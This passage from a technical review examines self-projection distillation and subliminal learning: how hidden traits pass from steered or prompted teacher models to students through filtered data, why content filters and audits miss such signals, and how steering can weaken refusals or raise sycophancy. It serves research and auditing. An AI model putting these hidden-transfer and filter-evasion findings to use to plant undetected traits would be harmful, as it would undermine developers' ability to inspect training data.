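With both methods, multiple-choice prompts led to a higher GSM8K score than mathematics prompts did. SSD, which uses no projection, gained 8.0 points from the multiple-choice prompts, and SPD gained 15.7. The 7.7-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors. SPD's lead over SSD on MBPP is clearer, at almost three standard errors, but more than half of it comes from SSD making the model worse at programming.

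A shared reasoning signal should help with more than one test of reasoning, but the multiple-choice student gained only 3.3 points on SVAMP. Mathematics training didn't help with BBH's reasoning tasks, and code training didn't help with SVAMP.

The other possibility is that training made the answers tidier in general, for example by teaching the model to state a result clearly. The untrained model's unusually low GSM8K score leaves plenty of room for such a gain. But this explanation doesn't fit all the evidence either. Tidier answers should also help on SVAMP, and the multiple-choice samples are poor examples of how to end an answer, because they mostly run on into new questions.

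To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could take the GSM8K problems that the untrained model got wrong and the multiple-choice student got right, then check whether the untrained model had already calculated the correct number somewhere in its answer. If it usually had, the student mainly learned to present its results better, and if not, the student's calculations improved.

### Calibration examples and prompts from the same dataset

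SPD's cross-field results can't show what the subspace contributes, because the calibration field and the prompt field always change together. The multiple-choice student differs from the mathematics student in its subspace, its training questions and the kind of text the model wrote in response. Any of these differences could explain its GSM8K score.

Let $p$ be the field of the prompts and $s$ the field of the calibration examples. A student's score on a given test can then be written as

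$$Y_{ps} = \mu + a_p + b_s + c_{ps}$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $a_p$ is the effect of the prompts, $b_s$ is the effect of the subspace, and $c_{ps}$ is any extra effect of that particular combination. Hao and colleagues measured only the three combinations in which $p$ and $s$ are the same. Their scores fit equally well if all the $b_s$ are zero and the subspaces don't differ in their effect at all.

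The code student also trained on about a sixteenth as many examples as the mathematics student, which alone may explain why code training transferred poorly to mathematics.

A crossed experiment would separate these effects by combining each of the three prompt sets with each of the three subspaces, using the same number of prompts every time. For each prompt set, it should also include one student trained on unprojected text and one trained with a random subspace of the same rank. That makes 15 students, or 45 with three seeds each. The code set limits each run to 464 prompts, so a run with the smallest model should take only minutes.

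Comparing subspaces with the prompts held fixed would help show where the gain comes from. If the multiple-choice prompts led to a GSM8K score of about 27 per cent with every subspace, including the random one, the gain would come from the prompts or from projection in general. If the score depended on the subspace, the choice of directions would matter. Each prompt set might also work best with its own subspace. This could be because the subspace selects a skill, or because a matching projection does the least damage to the generated text.

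### A code subspace on a mathematics problem

The only published example of a mismatched combination is the problem about two trains, where a code subspace changed the model's answer from 230 miles to 310. The hooked model assigned the distances wrongly and also added the two trains' distances together, although the problem asks how far each train went.

Hao and colleagues attribute the error to the directions that the projection removed. The model may need some of these directions to represent that both distances belong to each train, but their importance would not be apparent from 20 programming examples.

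This harm does not necessarily affect a student trained on code. The code student scored 13.3 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above the untrained model. It was trained only on programs, and it is tested on mathematics problems with the hooks off. The errors would enter its training text only if the hooked model also wrote solutions to mathematics problems, as it would in the crossed experiment.

A single example also doesn't show how often a mismatched subspace causes errors. Running the hooked model on GSM8K with each of the three subspaces would measure this without any training. Hao and colleagues don't report the hooked model's GSM8K score with a mismatched subspace.

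### Reusing a steering vector on other mathematics problems

Lu and colleagues varied the source of the direction separately from the training problems. They extracted steering vectors for their ACSD teacher from two collections of mathematics problems, OpenThoughts and DeepMath. DeepMath problems rated 3 or lower in difficulty count as easy, and those rated 7 to 10 count as hard. The table gives the student's average score on four sets of competition problems, and its third column gives each vector's cosine similarity to the original vector.

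| Source of the vector | Training problems | Similarity | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | none | – | 67.6 |
| OpenThoughts | OpenThoughts | 1.000 | 71.9 |
| OpenThoughts | hard DeepMath | 1.000 | 70.1 |
| easy DeepMath | hard DeepMath | 0.949 | 70.6 |
| hard DeepMath | hard DeepMath | 0.711 | 71.0 |

The last three students differ only in their vector. All three scored higher than the untrained model, by 2.5 to 3.4 points. The vector from the hard problems did best, but it led to only about 13 more correct answers out of 1,440 than the OpenThoughts vector. A vector from easy problems therefore works about as well for training on hard ones.

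Part of the reason may be that Lu and colleagues set a different token budget for each difficulty level. They allowed 6,144 tokens for the easy problems and 19,456 for the hard ones, so about half of the attempts counted as successful in each case. With a single budget, the two groups might have differed mainly in whether the model ran out of tokens.

The exact direction also mattered little when the researchers used fewer problems to build it. Vectors built from 16 to 256 OpenThoughts problems had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 to the original, and the students scored between 70.4 and 72.1 per cent, with the best score at 128 problems. But random vectors lowered the student's accuracy in earlier tests.

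All of this transfer is within mathematics. For programming, Lu and colleagues extracted a new vector from Codeforces attempts and used a third of the steering strength used for mathematics. They don't report whether the mathematics vector would have worked. It might help with code, since much of its signal seems to be about reaching an answer efficiently.

### When steering vectors generalise

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that many steering vectors generalise well, but some fail after reasonable changes to the prompt. Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly.

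A steering vector's effect can also change with the task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as emojis or a formal tone, from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many effects changed considerably, and more of them weakened in summaries than in emails. The vectors for section headers and second-person narration transferred poorly, while the effect of the vector for tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the measurement, because a different judge model rated the summaries and emails on a different scale.

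In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of crossed experiment that SPD lacks. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer, and used steering vectors meant to make the model mention the hint in its written reasoning. They extracted a vector for each of four kinds of hint and each of three datasets, then also applied each vector to the other hints or datasets.

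A vector's effect depended mostly on where it was applied. With Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models, a dataset's own vector increased mentions of the professor hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vectors from other datasets had similar effects on each. Across all three models, a vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with the effect of that setting's own vector (0.87 for hints, 0.97 for datasets), but only weakly with its effect in the setting it came from (0.11 and 0.22).

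The high correlations are partly an artefact, since both effects were measured against the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions for the two measurements, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75, though smaller samples also add noise. They also chose a different layer for each vector, so the results don't separate the effect of the layer from that of the setting.

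SPD's scores follow a different pattern. Its gain on GSM8K was 12.0, 2.3 or 15.7 points depending on the student's field, and its change on SVAMP ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 16.3. The source clearly affects these scores, but it includes the training prompts as well as the subspace.

Similar directions may help to predict transfer. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained models on one science topic at a time by reinforcement learning, then trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains in the original model. They measured transfer from topic $s$ to topic $t$ as

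$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(M_s, t) - \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{base}}, t)}{\mathrm{Acc}(M_t, t) - \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{base}}, t)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(M_s, t)$ is the accuracy on topic $t$ of the model trained on topic $s$. A value of 1 means that training on the other topic helped as much as training on the topic itself. This measure rose with the similarity between the two topics' vectors, which explained 91 per cent of its variation. But that result covers only six of the 12 possible pairs among physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas one topic may help another more than the reverse.

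By this measure, transfer from SPD's multiple-choice training was 1.31 to GSM8K but only 0.20 to SVAMP. The transfer of a single arithmetic skill would not easily explain such different values on two arithmetic tests. Hao and colleagues don't report how much their three subspaces overlap, but they could compare that overlap with these values.

But a low similarity doesn't rule out transfer. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With a 1.5B model on a science benchmark, the first set reached 67.5 per cent and the eighth still reached 62.0. Many directions besides the extracted one can therefore support a skill and produce nearly the same gain.

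Some vectors seem to help across fields. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) trained a vector to make a model answer as if it had seen the first half of a mathematics solution. They measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. For two small Qwen models, the reported gains were 1.97 and 2.25 per cent on competition mathematics, and 3.84 and 2.13 per cent on two benchmarks further from the training data. They also report that the vector transfers to logic questions and programming. The method trains the model's weights along with the vector, so the gains on the main benchmarks are not due to the vector alone.

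The training activations can partly predict whether steering will fail. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the link Braun found between well-separated classes and reliable steering holds across several model families. But on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between how well a classifier could detect mentions of a hint from the activations and how well steering worked, perhaps because their classifiers overfitted.

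Hundia and colleagues could use class separation to choose layers for both multiple-choice questions and longer answers. On multiple-choice questions with well-separated classes, an activation's position along the steering direction also indicated whether steering would succeed for an individual example, but for longer answers this worked only for some behaviours and models. Since SPD has to affect whole solutions, tests on single-letter answers may be a poor guide to its reliability.

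### Moving a direction to another model

Directions can sometimes be reused in closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) exchanged mathematics vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In most cases, the receiving model got a meaningful part of the gain that its own vectors gave it. Such an exchange requires models with the same number of layers and activation width, as the models in each group had.

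However, matching dimensions do not guarantee that a direction will transfer between models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports an attempt to transfer directions for reasoning habits, such as self-correction, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four of the six directions had no detectable correlation with the matching habit in the second model, and the strongest correlation was only 0.16. Steering at nine strengths produced no steady change in accuracy, answer length or the habits themselves. The results may differ from those of the successful exchange because that exchange used vectors at every layer, trained to improve mathematics scores, whereas these directions came from one layer and represented specific habits.

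*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes a way to move directions between models with different activation spaces. It expresses directions from several source models in a common coordinate system, averages them, and reconstructs the average in a new model using that model's activations on a set of anchors. The new model needs no labelled examples of the behaviour. This would save little for SPD, because extracting a new subspace already takes little effort.

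## Hidden traits that steered data passes to a student

A student can also acquire traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy developed a preference for owls too. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of reasoning.

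SPD's training text also comes from an altered copy of the student, so the alteration might leave similar traces in it.

### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

A single direction in the activations explains most of the effect, according to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, and trained each student on 10,000 filtered number lists. For every trait they computed two vectors in the residual stream:

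$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is an activation of the original model, $h_1$ is the same activation after fine-tuning, $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s$ is the system prompt. The teacher vector is the average change that the words "You love cats" make to the activations. The student vector is the average change that training makes, with no mention of cats.

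The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For a student trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues then removed or added the vectors at both ends of the process:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, while writing lists | keep the prompt, remove the teacher vector | its student acquires almost no preference |
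| Teacher, while writing lists | drop the prompt, add the teacher vector | its student acquires the preference |
| Trained student | reset its component along the student vector to the original model's value | more than half of the preference disappears |
| Original model | add the student vector | the preference appears without training |

The results were similar for code, for paraphrased text, and for a teacher that had acquired its preference by fine-tuning.

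The effect can be large. Six Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 67.7 per cent of their answers on average, compared with 2.0 per cent for the untrained model. The teacher vector accounts for only part of this effect. Adding it at one token position lowered the original model's loss on the teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction produced by the full cat prompt.

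The teacher vector also helps predict which traits a student will acquire. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well the vector steered the original model towards the animal and how often a trained student named it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training had an effect. Peacocks were an exception at first: the vector steered well, but the student had not acquired the preference after two epochs of training. It had after ten.

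### Students also learn random vectors

Blank and colleagues next replaced the system prompt with a steering vector. Some vectors represented a style, such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English, and others were random. In every case the student's activations moved towards the teacher's vector, reaching a cosine similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. But the student's behaviour changed noticeably only if the vector could steer the original model. They call the general process steering vector distillation and treat subliminal learning as the special case in which the vector has a recognisable meaning.

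A short calculation shows why even a random vector leaves a trace. Suppose the teacher adds a small vector $v$ to its activations, and training has so far shifted the student's by $u$. The expected loss is then approximately

$$\text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(u - v)^\top F\,(u - v)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, the measure of sensitivity that SCOPE-OPSD uses. At the start $u$ is zero, and the direction that lowers the loss fastest is $Fv$. Its product with $v$ is $v^\top F v$, which is never negative, and is zero only if $v$ leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. Training therefore pulls the student towards any vector that affects the teacher's text, whatever the vector means.

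Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component of this kind in a model's gradients on its teacher's lists. But the calculation covers only activations, and training changes weights. How well training turns this weak effect into a lasting shift depends on the set-up.

### The conditions for transfer

The most important condition is that teacher and student share a base model. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on lists from OLMo-3-7B and OLMo students on lists from Qwen, and neither acquired the other's preference. Even within one family, students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters did not pick up the 7B teacher's preference for cats. A steering vector changes the odds of particular numbers in ways specific to one model's weights, so training another model on those numbers doesn't steer it toward the same concept. However, Draganov and colleagues reported in *Phantom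 transfer* (2026) that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

LoRA also seems to make trait transfer more likely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different LoRA ranks on lists generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. Before this training, Qwen named cats in 9.5 per cent of answers.

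| LoRA rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming cats (%) | 10.7 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 |

The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from a prompted teacher under full fine-tuning. With steered teachers, the transfer was weaker but still present, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for every vector.

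Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, which may explain part of the pattern. Feng found transfer at all LoRA ranks after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data (*Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, 2026). Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, though a developer is more likely to run into it with a small adapter and ordinary settings.

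Researchers also disagree about whether the optimiser matters. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, scale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. Blank and colleagues found that SGD failed to transmit the preference, even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. They traced this to a few LoRA weights whose very large gradients outweigh the weak pull towards the teacher's vector. Nief and colleagues, however, found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the same settings.

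Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also got SGD to work, after an extensive search for settings. Their SGD learning rate for Qwen was 0.3, 1,500 times their rate for Adam. An adaptive optimiser therefore makes the effect much easier to produce but probably isn't necessary.

How often a student shows the trait also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that prompt but only 12.9 per cent with an empty one, close to the untrained model's 8.9. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. When the system prompt was empty throughout, the markers that structure a conversation could play the same role, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out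 those markers too.

Blank and colleagues also report that the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and that the Qwen results were less clear after ten epochs than after two. They cannot fully explain why scaling each weight's update separately should matter.

### Steered and prompted teachers

SPD edits its teacher's activations and leaves the prompt alone, so its teacher is more like a steered one than a prompted one. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared steered and prompted teachers using Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To get the steering vector for an animal, they took the model's activation after a prompt such as "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals. They added this vector at layer 14 of Gemma or layer 21 of Llama and collected 30,000 number lists from each teacher.

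Both kinds of student acquired the preference. In students of steered teachers, the change in activations closely matched the steering vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had received it. Hadley and Gultepe found that in Gemma, the words this change promoted most were spellings of "cats". Students of prompted teachers had no such peak, and the corresponding words were mostly meaningless.

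They then froze the model and trained a single vector on the lists. This transferred the preference even better than LoRA when the lists came from steered teachers, but failed when they came from prompted teachers.

This conflicts with Blank and colleagues, who found that one vector accounts for most of a prompt's effect. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe compared their prompted students with a vector for the topic of cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the average effect of the prompt itself. But that can't explain why a freely trained vector failed. Morgulis and Hewitt also failed to recover a vector from prompted data in preliminary tests. The models differed too, and Blank and colleagues often added their student vectors at every layer instead of one.

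The three studies agree that steered teachers pass hidden traits to their students. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector to make a model produce a chosen animal or sentence, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", and added it across a band of layers while the model wrote numbers. In four models, students of these teachers acquired the bias more strongly than students of prompted teachers. When they moved the start of the band to later layers, the imprint in the student moved too, and subtracting the vector instead of adding it usually reversed the imprint's direction. They also recovered a vector very similar to the original from the number lists alone. Transfer still varied a good deal between random seeds, and the students rarely produced the chosen sentences outright.

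A student's behaviour can therefore understate what the data contains. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found the same with prompted teachers. They searched for the system prompt that made a set of number lists most probable, and the prompt they found named the teacher's preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs with Qwen. The search also worked on lists from Llama models, whose students had barely changed. The Llama students began to show the teacher's preference when they added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table of token vectors.

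### Rival explanations

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that traits pass to the student through token entanglement. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in its output layer, so raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A model that prefers owls therefore writes those numbers slightly more often, and training a student to write them raises its score for "owl" in turn. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports a version of this explanation, using a hidden preference for one digit. Training tended to raise the scores of output vectors more when they overlapped more with the digit's neighbours (rank correlation 0.73 over 27 vectors). The scores of vectors with no overlap barely rose.

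But entanglement can't be the whole cause, because the effect remained when Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), they attribute the effect to divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. Leaving those positions out of the loss eliminated the effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that showing one kind of link between an animal and a number doesn't establish the others. The two may occur together in the output, have similar output vectors, or share an internal state that reveals or controls the answer.

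These explanations are mostly compatible with the vector account, because entanglement and divergence tokens concern where the signal is in the text, while steering vector distillation concerns how the student acquires it.

Log-linearity, the explanation in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), is broader, because it doesn't require a biased model to write anything. Their method starts with existing pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$ would strengthen a model's preference for the first:

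$$w = \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log p(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

If the prompt "You always agree with the user" raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.3 and that of the rejected one by 0.1, the pair's score is the difference, 0.2. Training on the highest-scoring pairs adds up many small tendencies in the same direction, even if no single pair looks sycophantic. Lecture notes from MIT describe the result as bringing out tendencies the model already had.

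Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way. Training on these pairs made that model and four unrelated models more sycophantic. Selection alone can therefore give a model a trait, and using a different base model for the student does not always prevent this.

### Why filtering by content fails

The preference for cats passed to the student in the number experiments even though the filters were strict. Blank and colleagues used a second model to look for anything related to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

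Such a filter judges one text at a time, but the signal lies in how often the teacher makes certain choices across many texts. Suppose a teacher's hidden preference shifts the odds between two equally suitable numbers from 50:50 to 52:48. Each such choice then provides about 0.0008 nats of evidence, measured by KL divergence. A list of 30 numbers provides 0.024 nats, so even an auditor who knew exactly what to look for could raise the odds that the teacher is biased by only about 2 per cent on average. But 10,000 lists provide 240 nats, which is overwhelming evidence, and the training loss sums over all of them.

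Discarding suspicious texts doesn't change this. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the altered model writes text $y$, $p(y)$ the probability that the original model does, and $S$ the set of texts that pass the filter. Among those texts,

$$\frac{q(y \mid S)}{p(y \mid S)} = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{p(S)}{q(S)}$$

The last factor is the same for every text, so filtering doesn't change the relative differences between the accepted texts. The filter removes the signal only if the sole difference between the altered and original models is how often their texts pass it.

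The same applies to a filter for correct answers. Two correct solutions to a word problem can differ in their opening words ("First" or "To find"), the order of their steps and their line breaks. A projection may change the odds of all these choices. Hadley and Gultepe point out that shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the data does destroy the signal. But rewriting projected solutions would probably also remove some of the layout that may be responsible for SPD's gains.

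### What this means for projected data

The next table compares the typical conditions in these studies with those of SPD.

| | Studies of steered teachers | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Student | same base model as the teacher | same base model as the teacher |
| Optimiser | usually Adam or AdamW | AdamW |
| LoRA | rank 8, attention and feed-forward blocks | rank 8, attention blocks only |
| Edit to the teacher | constant vector added to the residual stream | keys and values projected at two layers |
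| Training text | 10,000 or more number lists | 464 to 7,473 solutions or answers |

The factors in the first two rows, and LoRA itself, favour hidden transfer, but the other differences make it hard to predict. Nobody has published a test with projected keys and values, so any extension of the hidden-transfer findings to SPD is a hypothesis.

The student would most plausibly pick up the constant part of the value projection, which amounts to subtracting a fixed vector from the residual stream at every token. By the calculation above, training should pull the student towards that shift. The rest of the projection changes from token to token and is harder to copy. Deleting 64 of the 128 directions in a head's values is a rank-64 change to the matrix that computes them. A rank-8 LoRA correction can reproduce only a small part of that change, though it could learn the few components that affect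 the text most.

A student can learn the shift without gaining a recognisable trait. Students of randomly steered teachers learned the steering vectors with no noticeable change in character. The constant part of a projection isn't designed to represent anything either, but it isn't random. It is the part of the average activation on mathematics text that lies outside the chosen subspace, and it could include part of the model's tone or its readiness to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting it might strengthen or weaken such a tendency, and the change wouldn't be visible in a set of arithmetic solutions.

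Two observations suggest that the effect is limited. SPD's smallest student scores more than twice as high on SVAMP as the hooked model, so it can't have copied the whole edit. And if Hao and colleagues trained on plain text without conversation markers, as the samples suggest, transfer should be weaker, based on the results of Nief and colleagues.

### An experiment with number lists

Mathematics solutions are a poor test of hidden transfer, because the student also learns from what they visibly contain. A researcher could instead have the hooked model write number lists. The subspace would still come from mathematics examples, but the lists would contain no reasoning, layout or final answers to imitate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good choice, since hidden traits transfer well in it. Six teachers would write 10,000 lists each:

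1. the unaltered model;
2. the model with SPD's projection;
3. the model with a projection that leaves the mean activation in place;
4. the model with only the constant part of the value projection subtracted;
5. the model with a projection onto random directions of the same rank;
6. the model with a steering vector for cats, to check that the set-up can transmit a known trait.

The students would train with SPD's LoRA settings and the usual conversation markers. If $\mu$ is the mean value vector over the lists, written as a row, the predicted shift in the residual stream at a hooked layer is

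$$c = -\mu\,(I - P_V)\,W_O$$

The researcher would measure how far each student's activations moved along $c$ on unrelated prompts, compared with the student of the unaltered model. Movement in students 2 and 4 but not in student 3 would show that the constant part passes through the data. If student 3 also changed in a consistent direction of its own, the varying part would matter too. Tests of mathematics, refusals and stated preferences would show whether the shift affects behaviour. If the student of the cat-steered teacher did not pick up the steered trait, a negative result for the projections would be only weak evidence that they pass nothing on.

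With three random seeds, this takes 18 training runs. Each of Nief and colleagues' runs took just under an hour on one GPU, including generation and testing.

A second stage would return to SPD's real mathematics solutions and train two students on them, one that shares the teacher's base model and one from another model family. Visible features of the solutions, such as a clear layout, should help both students, while a hidden shift should appear mainly in the first.

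## How to check for unintended side effects

In most experiments on hidden traits, the researchers had planted the trait themselves and knew what to look for. A developer who trains a model on projected text doesn't know which traits might appear, so the checks must be broader. They can cover the hooked model, the text it writes, and the student. It makes sense to start with the hooked model, because checking it takes a few minutes and can reveal a problem before the developer goes through the rest of the run.

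### Testing the hooked model

A stable score on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a common check, is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested edits meant to stop models from answering certain harmful prompts. In two cases the MMLU score fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 points, but the model's answer rate on harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones in wording or structure fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points.

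The damage was close to the target of the edit, where a general benchmark has few questions. For SPD, the closest equivalent would be prompts that look like the training problems but call for a different response. If a word problem asks what a farmer earns from nine eggs but leaves out the price, the model should say that the price is missing. A model that has learned to end every solution with a number may invent a price instead.

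Steering can also affect behaviours unrelated to the one being steered. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three models to change refusals, hallucination or bias, then tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent on average. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, worsened most, by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination also shifted the political slant of the models' answers, by up to 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also describes how vectors built for harmless purposes can interfere with refusals.

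Hao and colleagues' six benchmarks test programming, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, so they would miss most of these changes.

Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects of an edit in one number. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$, $y'_d$ is the score with steering, and $D$ is the number of datasets outside the target area, the number is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

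Squaring the score changes before averaging them stops a ten-point gain on one dataset from cancelling a ten-point loss on another, but it also makes chance variation look like damage. If every score moves by about four points by chance, the root-mean-square change is about four even if the edit had no effect. Running the original model twice with different random seeds shows how much of the measured change is noise.

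A second check, which needs no labels, is to give both models ordinary prompts unrelated to the edit and measure the KL divergence between their predictions. Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting with an average divergence above 0.1 at the first token of the answer. A divergence of about 0.1 is equivalent to shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%. When they dropped this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

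SPD's hook stays on for the whole solution, so an average divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens, and checking only the first token could miss a large change. A better check would have the original model write full answers to the neutral prompts, run the hooked model over the same text, and average the divergence over all positions. There is no reason to expect 0.1 to be the right limit for SPD, because users never interact with the hooked model. The measure would be more useful for comparing ranks, or for checking whether the chosen subspace changes the model's predictions on ordinary text less than random directions do.

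If the projection weakens the hooked model's refusals, the student might pick up part of that change through steering vector distillation, even though the arithmetic solutions won't show it and the finished student runs without the projection. A problem in the hooked model's safety tests is therefore a reason to test the student more thoroughly in that area.

### Checking what the text contains

The visible properties of the text are the easiest to check. SPD's three datasets all come with answers or tests, so a developer can measure the error rate of each full training set. This check uses many more labels than SPD does, but only to inspect the data.

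A set of solutions can have a normal average length even if many are cut off early and many others ramble. The share of solutions that reach the length limit and the share that continue into a new problem are more informative. Measuring diversity requires comparing solutions with each other, because Deshpande and colleagues found that steering reduced variety between answers more than within them.

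The kind of error matters as well as the rate. A student model probably learns little from 500 unrelated errors, but it could learn to leave out the last multiplication if that many solutions all do so, as the projected solution to the runner problem did. If a fault affects 3 per cent of all the solutions, a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example.

### Looking for hidden signals in the data

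Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a model's activations or gradients reveal a hidden trait before any training. They ran the unaltered model on 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 from an unsteered one. The difference in average activations showed no trace of the animal the teacher was steered toward, but the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations aligned with the steering vector.

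The contrast between activations and gradients makes sense given how each is computed. Activations reflect how the model processes a text, and it processes different lists of numbers in much the same way. A gradient is computed from the difference between the model's predictions and the tokens the teacher wrote, so a small shift in token probabilities would show up there.

The gradient audit has serious limits, however:

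- The match was weaker in Llama than in Gemma. Adding the average gradient to Gemma's activations moderately increased its preference for the animal, but had no coherent effect in Llama.
- It found nothing in lists from prompted teachers.
- It worked only because the researchers already had a vector for each animal. The words that the gradients promoted most had nothing to do with animals, so an auditor without those vectors would probably not have identified the trait.

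The last limit matters less to a developer who made the data. With SPD, the developer can compute $c$, the constant shift that projecting the values is predicted to cause in the residual stream, and use it as the candidate vector. If the direction that lowers the loss aligns with $c$ on projected solutions but not on the model's unaltered solutions, the text probably carries that shift. A negative result would be less informative, because the rest of the projection's effect varies from token to token and no single vector describes it.

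Hu and colleagues' text-optimisation method needs no candidate vector. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the model put these vectors into words and builds a written prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. Five standard prompt-search methods, and variants of two of them, never named the animal in 20 runs each. Several found gibberish that predicted the data better than an empty prompt, which suggests that a signal was present but doesn't identify it.

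The new method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from prompted teachers, but in only 22 of 108 runs on data from steered teachers. In 36 of the failed runs, the candidate prompts included one that named the animal, but the method selected another that predicted the data better. A written prompt seems to describe the effect of a steering vector poorly, and it may describe a projection that deletes half of a head's directions even less well, so it would be little reassurance if this audit found nothing in SPD's data.

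A prompt that names a trait also needs checking. False alarms may be rare, since the method almost always returned generic prompts on randomly chosen preference data. But one prompt recovered from data selected for sycophancy included an unrelated remark about carbohydrates, and an older version of the technique produced a prompt about cats in its best run on lists from an owl-loving teacher.

Hu and colleagues also diluted the prompted data with ordinary number lists. The method began to identify the animal at roughly the same mixture at which students began to prefer it. So, at least for prompted data, the method seems to fail mainly when there is too little signal to change the student.

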